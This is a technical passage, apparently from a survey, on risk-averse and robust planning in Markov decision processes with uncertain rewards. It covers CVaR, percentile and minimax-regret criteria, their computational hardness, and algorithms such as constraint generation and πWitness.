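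*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) used k-of-N with neural networks. The agent saw images of handwritten digits and earned 1 for naming the digit, or 0.25 for an eleventh action equivalent to asking for help. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards and treated them as posterior samples. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. When it planned for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. An agent that used a single network asked for help on less than 2% of each. On digits, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help only 2% of the time.

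Nobody had told the agent that the eleventh action was safe. All the networks had learned that its reward is 0.25, but their predictions for the other actions differed when the image was unfamiliar. The agent's caution depended on these differences. If the networks had all made the same confident mistake, no choice of k and N would have made the agent cautious. The researchers stress that robust planning also needs a suitable belief.

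### Why the plan needs no recursion

Much of the literature on CVaR concerns a different problem, in which the reward is known and the agent wants to avoid a low total in a single run. Ordinary dynamic programming fails on this problem because the best action may depend on the history as well as the current state. For example, a gamble that would be unwise after a poor start can be reasonable for an agent that has already collected a lot. One correct method includes the reward collected so far in the state, but this makes the state space continuous and unbounded.

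A popular alternative adds the current tail fraction, which stays between 0 and 1, to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows with a one-step example that this method can miss the best policy however finely the algorithm divides that range. The method swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over reweighted probabilities, and the value it computes can be higher than any policy achieves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives an MDP in which no single policy on the enlarged state space is optimal for every initial tail fraction.

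None of this machinery is necessary when the uncertain reward is fixed once. Each return f · rᵢ already averages over the transitions, so CVaR is a function of N numbers that are all linear in f. The swap is valid because the achievable frequencies form a convex set and randomising averages two policies' returns under each reward. In the single-run problem, by contrast, randomising only means that some runs follow one policy and some the other. Remembering the past doesn't help with a fixed reward either because, as Chen and Bowling note, an agent that never observes its rewards learns nothing about them from the states it has visited.

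By contrast, Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion on the tail fraction does work for the percentile of a single run's total. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, instead find the optimum by solving a series of MDPs that each minimise the chance of missing a target. So CVaR is the easier criterion when the reward is uncertain, but the percentile has the simpler recursion when the risk comes from the transitions.

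An agent that replans partway through may still abandon a good plan. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, ε = 0.5, and chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. A safe action returns 4 in either room. A risky action returns 10 in the left room under reward 1 and 10 in the right room under reward 2, and otherwise 0. Taking the risky action in both rooms has an expected return of 5 under either reward, so the plan's CVaR is 5. But once the agent is in either room, the risky action has a CVaR of 0 and the safe action has a CVaR of 4. An agent that replans on arrival therefore always chooses the safe action and gets 4 instead of 5.

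The effect was large in the image task. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing images when it planned for all of them together, and on 89% when it planned for each separately. The networks' errors on different images partly cancel when the agent plans for them together. The right policy depends on whether the user cares about the total reward or the reward on each image.

### Estimating the tail

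The strongest practical argument against CVaR is that it can be hard to estimate. In the test from *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that favoured percentiles, the two rewards followed Student's t distributions. These have fatter tails with fewer degrees of freedom. One reward exceeded the other by between 5% and 25% of the quantity being estimated. Standard large-sample formulas show why the percentile did better. The table gives the standard error of each estimate as a share of the true value, for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 samples.

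| Distribution of the reward | Percentile value | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 6.6% | infinite |

For Gaussian rewards, CVaR is easier to estimate than the percentile, whose advantage comes entirely from extreme values. Many methods for learning rewards fix the length of the weight vector, which bounds the returns and rules out tails like those in the last row.

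Bounded returns can still include rare disasters. Suppose a policy returns −1,000 under one reward function, which has probability 1 in 1,000, and 10 under all others. Its CVaR at ε = 0.05 is −10.2. A planner with 1,000 independent samples has a 37% chance of drawing no disaster and estimating the CVaR as 10, and an 18% chance of drawing exactly two and estimating it as −30.4. The estimated percentile value is almost certain to be 10. That estimate is stable only because it leaves out the disaster, so its stability is a poor reason to prefer it when disasters are the concern.

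Choosing the policy with the best estimate also favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance, as it does when a planner maximises the average. Lobo and colleagues prove that an exact posterior removes this bias. Averaged over possible data sets, the chosen policy's return is then at least as high as its value under the mixed objective. Their theorem concerns uncertain transitions, but the argument is the same for rewards. The planner can get closer to the exact posterior by drawing more samples, which usually takes only computing time.

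Drawing more samples from a posterior can't correct errors in its tail. Few observations bear on unlikely rewards, so their probabilities depend mostly on the prior and on assumptions such as how often people make mistakes. CVaR uses those probabilities directly. Suppose we change the probability of reward 3 in the running example and adjust reward 1 to compensate. With ε = 0.25, the CVaR agent takes A if that probability is below 0.036, B if it is between 0.036 and 0.125, and C if it is higher. A percentile agent takes A up to 0.25 and C above that. The percentile agent is less sensitive to small errors in the posterior, but for most probabilities below 0.25 it accepts a risk that the CVaR agent would refuse.

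A planner who distrusts the posterior can choose a smaller ε, which lets the imagined adversary multiply each probability by up to 1/ε. This protects against a posterior that assigns too little probability to a bad reward, but not against a bad reward missing from the samples, because its probability stays zero when multiplied.

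## Which criteria are hard to compute

Planning for the average reward, the worst reward, or CVaR over sampled rewards takes a single linear program. Nobody knows a comparable method for the percentile of a general posterior, or for minimax regret over a polytope of rewards, because both problems are NP-hard. If any NP-hard problem had an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so would thousands of other problems for which researchers have looked for one and failed. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one.

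The table assumes known transition probabilities and allows randomised policies. Standard methods solve both linear programs and cone programs efficiently.

| Criterion | Short list of rewards | Polytope of rewards | Gaussian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Linear program | – | Linear program |
| Maximin | Linear program | Linear program | – |
| Worst-case baseline regret | Linear program | Linear program | – |
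| Minimax regret | Linear program | NP-hard | – |
| CVaR | Linear program | – | Cone program |
| Percentile value | NP-hard | – | Cone program (ε up to 0.5) |

The dashes are there because a polytope supplies no probabilities, and a Gaussian posterior excludes no reward and so has no worst case.

### Regret over a short list

With a list of rewards r₁, …, rₖ, the agent first solves k ordinary MDPs to find the best achievable return vᵢ under each reward. It then solves

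minimise δ over f and δ, subject to vᵢ − f · rᵢ ≤ δ for every i, and the flow constraints with f ≥ 0.

The vᵢ are now fixed numbers, so every constraint is linear. The bound δ also holds for every mixture of the listed rewards, because a policy's regret under a mixture is at most the same mixture of its regrets under the individual rewards. In the running example, B's regret is at most 2 under any mixture of the three reward functions.

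If a polytope has few corners, the agent can list them and use this program. But a polytope defined by a few inequalities can have an enormous number of corners.

### Regret over a polytope

The regret of a fixed policy f under reward r is the maximum of (g − f) · r over achievable frequencies g. Each g gives a linear function of r, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so an adversary who maximises regret must maximise a convex function. The maximum is at a corner of the reward polytope, but a corner can have higher regret than all its neighbours and still be far from the maximum. The maximin adversary's problem is easier because it minimises f · r, which is linear in r, so a corner with a lower value than all its neighbours is the minimum over the whole polytope.

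Separate intervals for n rewards give 2ⁿ corners. The adversary could search over policies instead, since the worst rewards for a given policy g are easy to find. The adversary sets each reward to its upper bound where g visits more often than f, and to its lower bound where g visits less often. But the number of deterministic policies also grows exponentially, reaching about 9.8 million with 10 states and 5 actions.

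A large number of corners doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a cleverer search might avoid enumerating them. Averbakh and Lebedev proved in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (2005) that minimising the largest regret in a linear program is strongly NP-hard when each coefficient of the objective can take any value in its own interval. "Strongly" means that the problem remains hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Planning problems are a special kind of linear program and might still be easier, but Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues cite that theorem in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (2017) as the reason exact methods don't scale.

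A reduction from the maximum-cut problem shows how intervals alone can cause the difficulty. That problem asks how to colour the points of a network red or blue so that as many links as possible join points of different colours, and it is NP-hard. For a network with m links, call one end of each link its first end and the other its second end. The planning problem then works as follows:

- An episode starts at one of the points, with probability proportional to its number of links.
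- The agent chooses red or blue, and chance picks one of that point's links.
- The agent moves to the state for that link if it chose red at the link's first end or blue at its second end. Otherwise the episode ends.
- Each link state has its own unknown reward between −1 and 1. Nothing else pays anything, and there is no discounting.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every point reaches each link state with probability 1/(2m). A fixed colouring reaches it with the same probability if the link's two ends have the same colour. If they have different colours, the probability is either 1/m or 0. The adversary can set the reward to 1 where it is 1/m and to −1 where it is 0, so every link between different colours adds 1/(2m) to the coin-tossing agent's regret. The agent's maximum regret is therefore the size of the largest cut divided by 2m. In a triangle, the largest cut contains two of the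 three links, so the maximum regret is 1/3.

No policy has lower maximum regret than the coin-tosser. Swapping red and blue in any policy leaves its maximum regret unchanged, and an even mixture of the two versions visits the link states exactly as often as the coin-tosser does. An efficient way to compute minimax regret would therefore also solve the maximum-cut problem efficiently. In this construction the best policy is obvious and only its maximum regret is hard to compute, whereas Xu and Mannor's theorem concerns finding the policy.

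Even checking for zero regret can be hard. *Complexity of necessary efficiency in interval linear programming and multiobjective linear programming* proves that deciding whether a solution is optimal for every objective within the intervals is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but nobody knows an efficient way to rule one out. The same paper shows that the check is easy for a non-degenerate basic solution, which is a corner of the feasible region where only the constraints needed to define it are tight. In an MDP, the check is easy for any policy that visits every state. Such a policy is optimal unless changing one action in one state would improve it, and the gain from each change is linear in the reward, so the check takes one linear program per state-action pair. An agent can use it to decide whether to stop asking about the reward.

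### The percentile

The percentile criterion is hard to compute even for a short list of rewards. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are "highly intractable". They proved that percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why a list doesn't help. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Suppose there are n variables and m clauses. The agent passes through n states in a fixed order, one for each variable, and chooses "true" or "false" in each. There are 2n + m equally likely reward functions:

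- For each clause, one reward function pays 1 for every choice that makes a part of the clause true.
- For each variable, one reward function pays 1 for choosing "true" in its state, and another pays 1 for choosing "false".

Suppose the agent wants a return of at least 1 under as many of these reward functions as possible. It must fail under at least one for each variable, because it can't always choose both "true" and "false". It can reach 1 under all the others only if it always makes the same choice in each state and those choices make every clause true. So for the tail fraction ε = n/(2n + m), the best percentile value is at least 1 exactly when the clauses have a solution. Adding reward functions that give a return of 1 whatever the agent does makes ε smaller, so the problem is also hard for small tail fractions.

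The percentile value of a given policy is easy to compute by sorting its returns. Finding the policy with the highest percentile value is hard because the planner must choose which rewards to leave out, and each choice leads to a different maximin problem. With 100 equally likely samples and ε = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to leave out five. With 1,000 samples, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to leave out 50. The maximum regret of a given policy is hard to evaluate over a polytope, but it is convex in f, so a planner who could evaluate it efficiently could also minimise it.

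Claims about how hard percentile criteria are to compute can seem contradictory because they concern different problems. *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, reports that percentile optimisation in MDPs is NP-hard in general but tractable when the parameters are uncertain. The tractability claim holds for Gaussian rewards, but not for an arbitrary list of samples.

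### Uncertain transitions and deterministic policies

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, from August 2026, contains another hardness theorem for minimax regret, which also uses 3-SAT but with uncertain transitions. The agent again chooses true or false in one state for each variable, but there is now one candidate MDP for each clause. In the MDP for "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", an agent that chooses "true" for x₁ moves at once to a success state and earns 1. If it chooses "false", it goes on to x₂, where "true" also leads to success. An agent that passes the last variable without satisfying the clause ends in a failure state and earns nothing.

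The best return in each MDP is 1, because any single clause is easy to satisfy. A policy that doesn't know which MDP it is in has zero regret only if its choices satisfy every clause, so a method that finds the minimax-regret policy would solve 3-SAT. (The published proof counts the reward as 1 whenever it arrives, although the paper discounts returns. The argument works if the reward for success grows by a factor of 1/γ with each later state.)

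This theorem is consistent with the linear program for a short list, because that program requires a policy to have the same occupancy frequencies under every candidate. Ahmed and colleagues show that when transitions differ between candidates, the constraints contain products of the policy's probabilities and its values. The theorem's construction also makes it hard to maximise the worst return or even the average return, because the best return is 1 in every MDP it uses.

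The paper considers only deterministic policies that ignore the past. Its reduction would still work if policies could randomise, because an agent has zero regret only if every set of choices it might make satisfies all the clauses. But when only rewards are uncertain, randomising makes a large difference. A deterministic policy that returns at least 1 under all m clause rewards from the percentile reduction is a solution to 3-SAT, so maximin over a short list of rewards is NP-hard for deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin in each state has an expected return of 1.5 under every clause reward, and it doesn't have to solve 3-SAT to get it.

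Baseline regret is also easier to compute when rewards are uncertain than when transitions are. The shortfall against a fixed policy with frequencies b is (b − f) · r, which is linear in r, so the dual program for maximin planning still applies. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow prove in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that the problem becomes NP-hard when transitions are uncertain, even for (s, a)-rectangular sets. The adversary must find transitions that hurt the agent's policy but help the baseline, which is hard even when the agent's policy is fixed. If the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly, the baseline's return is constant and the problem can again be solved efficiently.

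### Why planning stage by stage fails for regret

Dynamic programming makes maximin planning efficient for rectangular sets, so it is natural to try a similar recursion for regret. Such a recursion exists for a single known reward. The gap of an action is the return that the agent loses by taking it and then acting optimally. Rigter and colleagues prove that a policy's regret is the expected sum of the gaps of its actions. They then let an adversary choose the model that maximises the regret at each step.

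The original paper wrongly claimed that this method is exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent. Rigter acknowledges the error in the thesis, and Rigter and colleagues attached a correction to the paper in 2023.

A small example illustrates the problem. The agent can stop for an uncertain reward between 4 and 8, or continue to a second state, where it chooses between a reward of exactly 5 and an uncertain one between 0 and 10. The two uncertain rewards are independent, and rewards are not discounted.

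| Policy | True maximum regret | Stage-by-stage figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 6 | 6 |
| Continue, take the 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Continue, take the uncertain reward | 8 | 8 |

If the agent makes fixed choices, it should continue and take the 5, which has a regret of at most 5. Continuing loses 3 if stopping would have paid 8 and the uncertain reward in the second state is at most 5. Taking the 5 loses another 5 if that same reward is 10. No single reward function produces both losses, but the recursion adds them to get 8, and the resulting policy is to stop at once.

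Independence lets the adversary choose any combination of rewards across state-action pairs, but each pair must have a single value. This restriction never matters in maximin planning, because each reward affects the return only where the agent collects it, and its lowest value is always the worst. But a gap depends on the best achievable return, so one reward can affect the gaps at several steps, including steps where the agent doesn't collect it.

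The recursion can overstate a policy's maximum regret but never understate it, because it gives the adversary too much freedom. Rigter and colleagues bound this error, and when only rewards differ, the bound is H(d + 2D), where H is the expected number of steps, d is the largest difference in any one reward between candidates, and D is the largest difference in the best achievable return from any state. The bound is loose. In the example it is 40, while the actual error is 3.

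They also reduce the error by letting the adversary change the model only every n steps, while the agent plans each block of n steps as a whole. In the example, n = 2 gives the right answer. On 250 random treatment-planning problems with uncertain transitions, lengthening the blocks from one step to three reduced the average maximum regret from 0.60 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the worst result of any method on that problem. However, longer blocks make the calculation for each block harder.

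### Should hardness count against a criterion?

An NP-hardness theorem shows that some instances are hard for every known method, but the instances that arise in practice may be much easier. On 9 of 13 benchmark problems, the exact solver in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* found a single deterministic policy and proved it optimal within five minutes. The number of states is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the solver needed 9 seconds for a maintenance problem with 501 states but couldn't finish the proof for a grid with 36 states.

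For regret over a polytope, the number of separate unknowns in the reward matters more. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured outcomes, as in Shi and Knox's framework, the feasible set has few dimensions and usually few corners. A three-dimensional polytope with 40 faces has at most 76 corners, so we can list them and solve the problem exactly with the linear program for a list of rewards. Dozens of separate intervals produce too many corners to list.

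In the hard cases, a planner mainly loses the guarantee. A planner can replace the polytope with a list of sampled rewards, but the resulting bound covers only mixtures of the samples, so the true maximum regret may be higher. When each reward has its own interval, the planner can get a safe upper bound by taking the best return with every reward at its highest and subtracting the policy's return with every reward at its lowest. That bound can be far too high because it evaluates the two policies under different rewards. In the triangle example, if each point is the first end of one link, the bound is 1 and the true maximum regret is 1/3. Petrik and colleagues criticise the same shortcut in comparisons with a baseline, where it may fail to show that even the baseline is as good as itself.

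Computational hardness is a serious objection to minimax regret when a planner needs a certified bound and many rewards are separately uncertain. It is less serious for the percentile criterion, because the planner can still report the exact percentile value of any policy the search finds, at least over the sampled rewards. The planner doesn't know whether a better policy exists. For a planner who already has a short list of possible rewards, minimax regret is the easier criterion to compute.

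Switching to an easier criterion can also give a worse result than solving the intended one approximately. In the running example, a planner who wanted low regret but used maximin because it is easier to compute would choose C instead of B. This would raise the maximum regret from 2 to 7, so any approximate method that kept maximum regret within 5 of the minimum would do at least as well.

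## Algorithms for minimax regret

The linear program for a short list of rewards also gives the minimax-regret policy for a polytope if it includes the constraint v(r) − f · r ≤ δ for every corner r, where v(r) is the best achievable return under r. There may be far too many corners to list, but usually only a few constraints affect the solution, so an algorithm that finds those few can ignore the rest.

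### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier took this approach in 2009, using a standard technique called constraint generation. Their algorithm alternates between a master problem, which chooses the planner's policy, and a subproblem, which chooses the adversary's reply.

The master problem is the linear program above with only the constraints collected so far. Its solution is a policy f and a value δ. Since some constraints are missing, δ is never higher than the true minimax regret.

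The subproblem finds the feasible reward under which f has the largest regret. This regret is an upper bound on the minimax regret. If this bound equals δ, then f is optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the reward gives a constraint that f violates. The algorithm adds this constraint to the master problem and repeats.

The master problem is easy, but the subproblem isn't. If the adversary's policy has frequencies g, the regret g · r − f · r multiplies unknown frequencies by unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier avoid these products by describing the adversary's policy through its values instead. Let V(s) be the adversary's value in state s, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and then following the adversary's policy, and let I(s, a) be 1 if that policy takes a in s and 0 if it doesn't. The subproblem is then

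maximise Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − f · r over r, V, Q and I,

subject to

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′,
- Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a) · (1 − I(s, a)),
- Σₐ I(s, a) = 1 in every state, with every I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1, and r in R.

M(s, a) is large enough that the upper limit on V(s) has no effect for actions the adversary doesn't take. For the action it does take, the two limits force V(s) to equal Q(s, a). This is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, in this case one for each state-action pair. Solvers search over the possible values of these variables, and the time can grow exponentially with their number.

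### Three rounds on a small problem

Suppose the agent takes one of three actions, X, Y or Z, with probabilities x, y and z, and the episode then ends. X returns between 0 and 10, Y returns between 2 and 6, and Z always returns 5. The algorithm starts with the policy that always takes Z.

In round 1, the subproblem gives Z a maximum regret of 5, which occurs when X returns 10. Y's return doesn't affect this regret, so suppose the solver sets it to 2. The new constraint is 10 − (10x + 2y + 5z) ≤ δ.

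In round 2, the master problem has only this constraint, and always taking X satisfies it with δ = 0. But X has a maximum regret of 6, which occurs when X returns 0 and Y returns 6. The new constraint is 6 − (6y + 5z) ≤ δ.

In round 3, the smallest δ that satisfies both constraints is 3, with x = 0.4 and z = 0.6. Solving the subproblem shows that this policy's maximum regret is also 3, so the algorithm stops.

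| Round | Policy | Lower bound on minimax regret | Maximum regret of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always Z | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Always X | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | X with probability 0.4, Z with probability 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The lower bound never falls as constraints accumulate, but the policy's maximum regret can rise, as it did in round 2. A planner who runs out of time can use the best policy found so far and report both bounds. The number of rounds depends partly on which values the solver happens to choose. If it had set Y's return to 6 in round 1, the algorithm would have needed a fourth round.

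Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random MDPs with 50 reward intervals. It needed relatively few constraints, and the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. Solving the integer programs took almost all the computing time, and Regan and Boutilier concluded that exact solutions were feasible only for small MDPs.

### Relaxing the integer program

Letting each I(s, a) take any value between 0 and 1 is a simple way to save time, because the subproblem becomes an ordinary linear program. The adversary can then split its choice between two actions, and V(s) may exceed the value of both.

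This can happen in round 1 of the example. For each action, M can be the highest possible return of any action minus that action's lowest possible return, which gives 10 for X, 8 for Y and 5 for Z. Suppose X returns 5, Y returns 6, and the adversary gives each a weight of 1/2. The upper limits on V are then 5 + 5 for X, 6 + 4 for Y and 5 + 5 for Z. V can therefore be 10, although no action returns more than 6.

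The value is wrong, but the reward is still feasible, so Regan and Boutilier keep the reward and solve an ordinary MDP to find the best return under it. Here the best return is 6, so the algorithm would record Z's regret as 1 instead of 5.

With the relaxation, the subproblem can understate a policy's maximum regret but never overstate it. The algorithm may therefore stop too early, and it no longer gives an upper bound on the minimax regret, though the value of the master problem is still a lower bound. In tests on random MDPs, averaged over 100 runs, the relative error in minimax regret was well under 10% and didn't grow with the number of states. Measuring the error requires the exact answer, though, so these tests are evidence only about small problems. On a larger problem with 90 states and 10 actions, which involved allocating computing resources between servers, each relaxed computation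 took less than 3 seconds.

### The adversary's policy is always nondominated

The best achievable return v(r) is a maximum of linear functions of r, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Each piece corresponds to a nondominated policy, meaning one that is optimal for some feasible reward.

The adversary always pairs its reward with the best policy for that reward, so the adversary's policy is always nondominated. If Γ is a complete list of the nondominated policies, the maximum regret of f is

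MR(f) = max over g ∈ Γ of [ max over r ∈ R of (g − f) · r ].

With g and f fixed, the inner maximum is a small linear program. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier used this to replace the integer program with one linear program for each policy in Γ. In round 3 of the example, these programs give regrets of 3 against X, 3 against Y and 2 against Z.

A policy can be nondominated without being optimal at any corner of the reward polytope. In the running example, B isn't the best action under any of the three rewards, but under an even mixture of rewards 1 and 3 it returns 4.5, compared with 2.5 for A and 3 for C. Xu and Mannor proved that there is always a minimax-regret policy that is a mixture of nondominated policies, and they put all of Γ into one large linear program.

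Regan and Boutilier compared the methods on random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions. Xu and Mannor's program took more than 100 seconds when Γ contained over 1,000 policies. Constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long with Γ as with integer programs.

### Finding every nondominated policy

To build Γ, Regan and Boutilier adapted an algorithm for planning with hidden states and called it πWitness. It works as follows:

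1. Pick any feasible reward and put an optimal policy for it on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and change it slightly, so that the agent starts in some state s with some action a and then follows the old policy.
3. Use a linear program to look for a feasible reward under which this changed policy beats everything on the list. Such a reward is called a witness.
4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for it and add the optimal policy to the list. Keep looking until no change to any listed policy has a witness.

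The list is then complete. If a policy were missing, there would be some reward r under which no listed policy is optimal. Some change of action in a single state would then improve the listed policy that does best under r. The changed policy would beat every listed policy under r, so r would be a witness.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of reward constraints and the number of nondominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore tractable for any class of problems in which the number of nondominated policies stays small. That number depends less on the size of the MDP than on the number of separate unknowns in the reward.

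In one experiment, the reward was the sum of two terms, each depending on one yes-or-no feature of the state. Increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. At 32 states there were about 8, and πWitness found them in 1.2 seconds. Regan and Boutilier call this reward two-dimensional, although each term has two unknown values. In their next experiment, which kept the number of states at 64 and varied the number of unknowns, they count such rewards as four-dimensional.

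| Unknown values in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The averages hide a wide spread, since the standard deviation for eight unknowns was about 5,500 policies.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found that building Γ takes much longer than using it, and developed a faster way to build it. In πWitness, each linear program contains a constraint for every policy on the list, so the programs grow with the list. Oh and Kim instead divide the feasible set into regions, one for each nondominated policy. Testing whether a policy is optimal takes one inequality for each state-action pair, so its region has at most that many faces. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each face,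 solves the MDP on the other side, and continues until it finds no new regions. The work for each region doesn't depend on the number already found, so the total time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. In their tests, this was typically several orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

Their experiments also show that the number of nondominated policies depends on more than the number of unknowns. With 64 states and a four-dimensional reward, their random problems had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average, a thousand times as many as in Regan and Boutilier's test with the same number of states and unknowns.

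### Working with part of the list

A planner can stop building the list early. Let ṽ(r) be the best return under r among the policies found so far, and let ε be the largest value of v(r) − ṽ(r) over the feasible rewards. Regan and Boutilier prove that an algorithm using the partial list understates the minimax regret by at most ε, and that the policy it outputs has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the minimax regret.

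The second bound can be halved. With the partial list, the algorithm calculates regret from ṽ(r) instead of v(r), which understates every policy's maximum regret by between 0 and ε. The smallest calculated maximum regret is therefore no higher than the true minimax regret, and the chosen policy's true maximum regret is at most ε above that calculated value.

Suppose the list for the small problem contains X and Z but not Y. The largest error is 1, when Y returns 6 and X returns at most 5. The algorithm mixes X and Z equally and calculates a maximum regret of 2.5, which is 0.5 below the minimax regret of 3. The mixture's true maximum regret is 3.5, against Y, which is 0.5 above the minimax regret. Both differences are within the bound of 1. Leaving out Y causes these errors even though the best policy never takes it.

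The order in which the algorithm finds policies makes a big difference. Regan and Boutilier first changed the policies that had most improved the approximation when they joined the list. They tested this order on random MDPs with five actions and six unknown reward values. With 256 states, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 500 policies, which took under two hours to find. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough and took under an hour. Given the list, computing regret took less than half a second, so the slow search for policies can be done once, before questioning the user.

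Oh and Kim's approximate method follows random straight lines through the set of rewards and collects the policy of each region that a line crosses. It needs no linear programs to find policies. On the problems with about 10,700 nondominated policies, it brought the error below 1% in 33 seconds, using 842 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds to bring the error below 5%, using only 72 policies, and didn't reach 1% within 20 minutes. A planner who will compute regret many times may still prefer πWitness, because its shorter list of policies makes every later computation faster.

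### Updating the list during questioning

In these experiments, the researchers knew the error because they had also solved the problem exactly. In practice, a planner needs an error bound that doesn't require the exact solution. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) provides one by identifying where the error can be largest. Within the region where a given policy is the best on the list, ṽ(r) is linear. Since v(r) is convex, the error v(r) − ṽ(r) is also convex there, so it is largest at a corner of the region.

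The algorithm solves an ordinary MDP at every corner of every region, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error, and recalculates the regions that have changed. The largest error at any corner is ε, so the planner has a bound at every step. On problems with 128 states and six unknown rewards, 500 policies reduced the bound to well under 1% of its initial value. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small MDPs, but its advantage narrowed when the reward had eight unknowns.

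As a user answers questions, the feasible set of rewards shrinks and some policies on the list become dominated. Regan and Boutilier remove these policies and use the space for new ones. To reduce the computation needed to find dominated policies, they store each policy with the reward for which they found it. If that reward is still feasible, the policy is still nondominated. Otherwise, they check it with a linear program.

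They tested this on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The model has 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown values in the reward. To keep each regret computation under one second, they limited the list to fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list, the upper bound on minimax regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial value. When they spent ten seconds updating the list after each question, the bound fell to zero, which proved that the final policy was optimal. A short list can therefore be enough for an exact answer if it is updated as the feasible set shrinks.

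### Sampling models when transitions are uncertain

None of these methods carries over directly to uncertain transitions, because the constraints then contain products of a policy's probabilities and values. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) sample a list of complete models, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities, and minimise the largest regret over the list. Each product in the constraints has the form π · q, where π is the probability of an action and q is its value in one of the sampled models.

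For a deterministic policy, π is 0 or 1, and the same device that Regan and Boutilier used for the adversary's choice makes the constraints linear. For a randomised policy, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite the product as a difference of squares,

π · q = ((q + π)/2)² − ((q − π)/2)²,

and approximate each square with straight segments. More segments make the result more accurate but the integer program larger. Before solving it, they remove any action whose highest possible value is below another action's lowest possible value in every sampled model.

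Their method also favours samples whose optimal policies differ, because a second model with the same optimal policy adds little. On a grid of 16 cells with five time steps, 15 such samples brought the calculated regret within 10% of the regret on 250 test models. This is encouraging, but the grid is tiny, and 15 samples might easily miss a rare but important model in a larger problem.

Because these integer programs are large, Ahmed and colleagues looked for quantities that resemble regret but are easier to minimise. One is the sum of the differences between each action's immediate reward and the highest immediate reward available in the same state. Minimising this sum can favour a much worse action. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 10, the measure is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. Another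 measure is the lowest regret that a policy can reach by changing its actions at a single time step. In tests on stock control and disaster rescue, policies that minimised this second measure consistently had lower maximum regret than policies from the direct approximation. The direct method presumably did worse because of its approximation of regret, since no policy can have lower maximum regret than an exact minimax-regret policy over the same models.

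Rigter and colleagues keep the true definition of regret but calculate it one state at a time. For a single known model without discounting, the regret of a policy π from state s satisfies

reg(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ gap(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′) ],

where the inner sum runs over next states s′ and gap(s, a) is the gap of action a, as before. Their algorithm solves each sampled model to find the gaps, then goes through the states repeatedly and chooses a policy for the next block of n steps from each.

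Each of these choices is made by solving an integer program that covers only the states the agent can reach in n steps. The program's size grows exponentially with n but doesn't depend directly on the total number of states. On the treatment-planning problems, which had 140 states and 15 sampled models, raising n from 1 to 3 increased the average time from 5 to 78 seconds. Solving a single integer program for the whole problem produced no solution within the 600-second limit.

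### An exact search over deterministic policies

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* introduces KAPS, an exact algorithm for a finite list of models. It uses branch and bound, which divides the possible policies into groups and discards any group that can't contain a policy better than the best one found so far.

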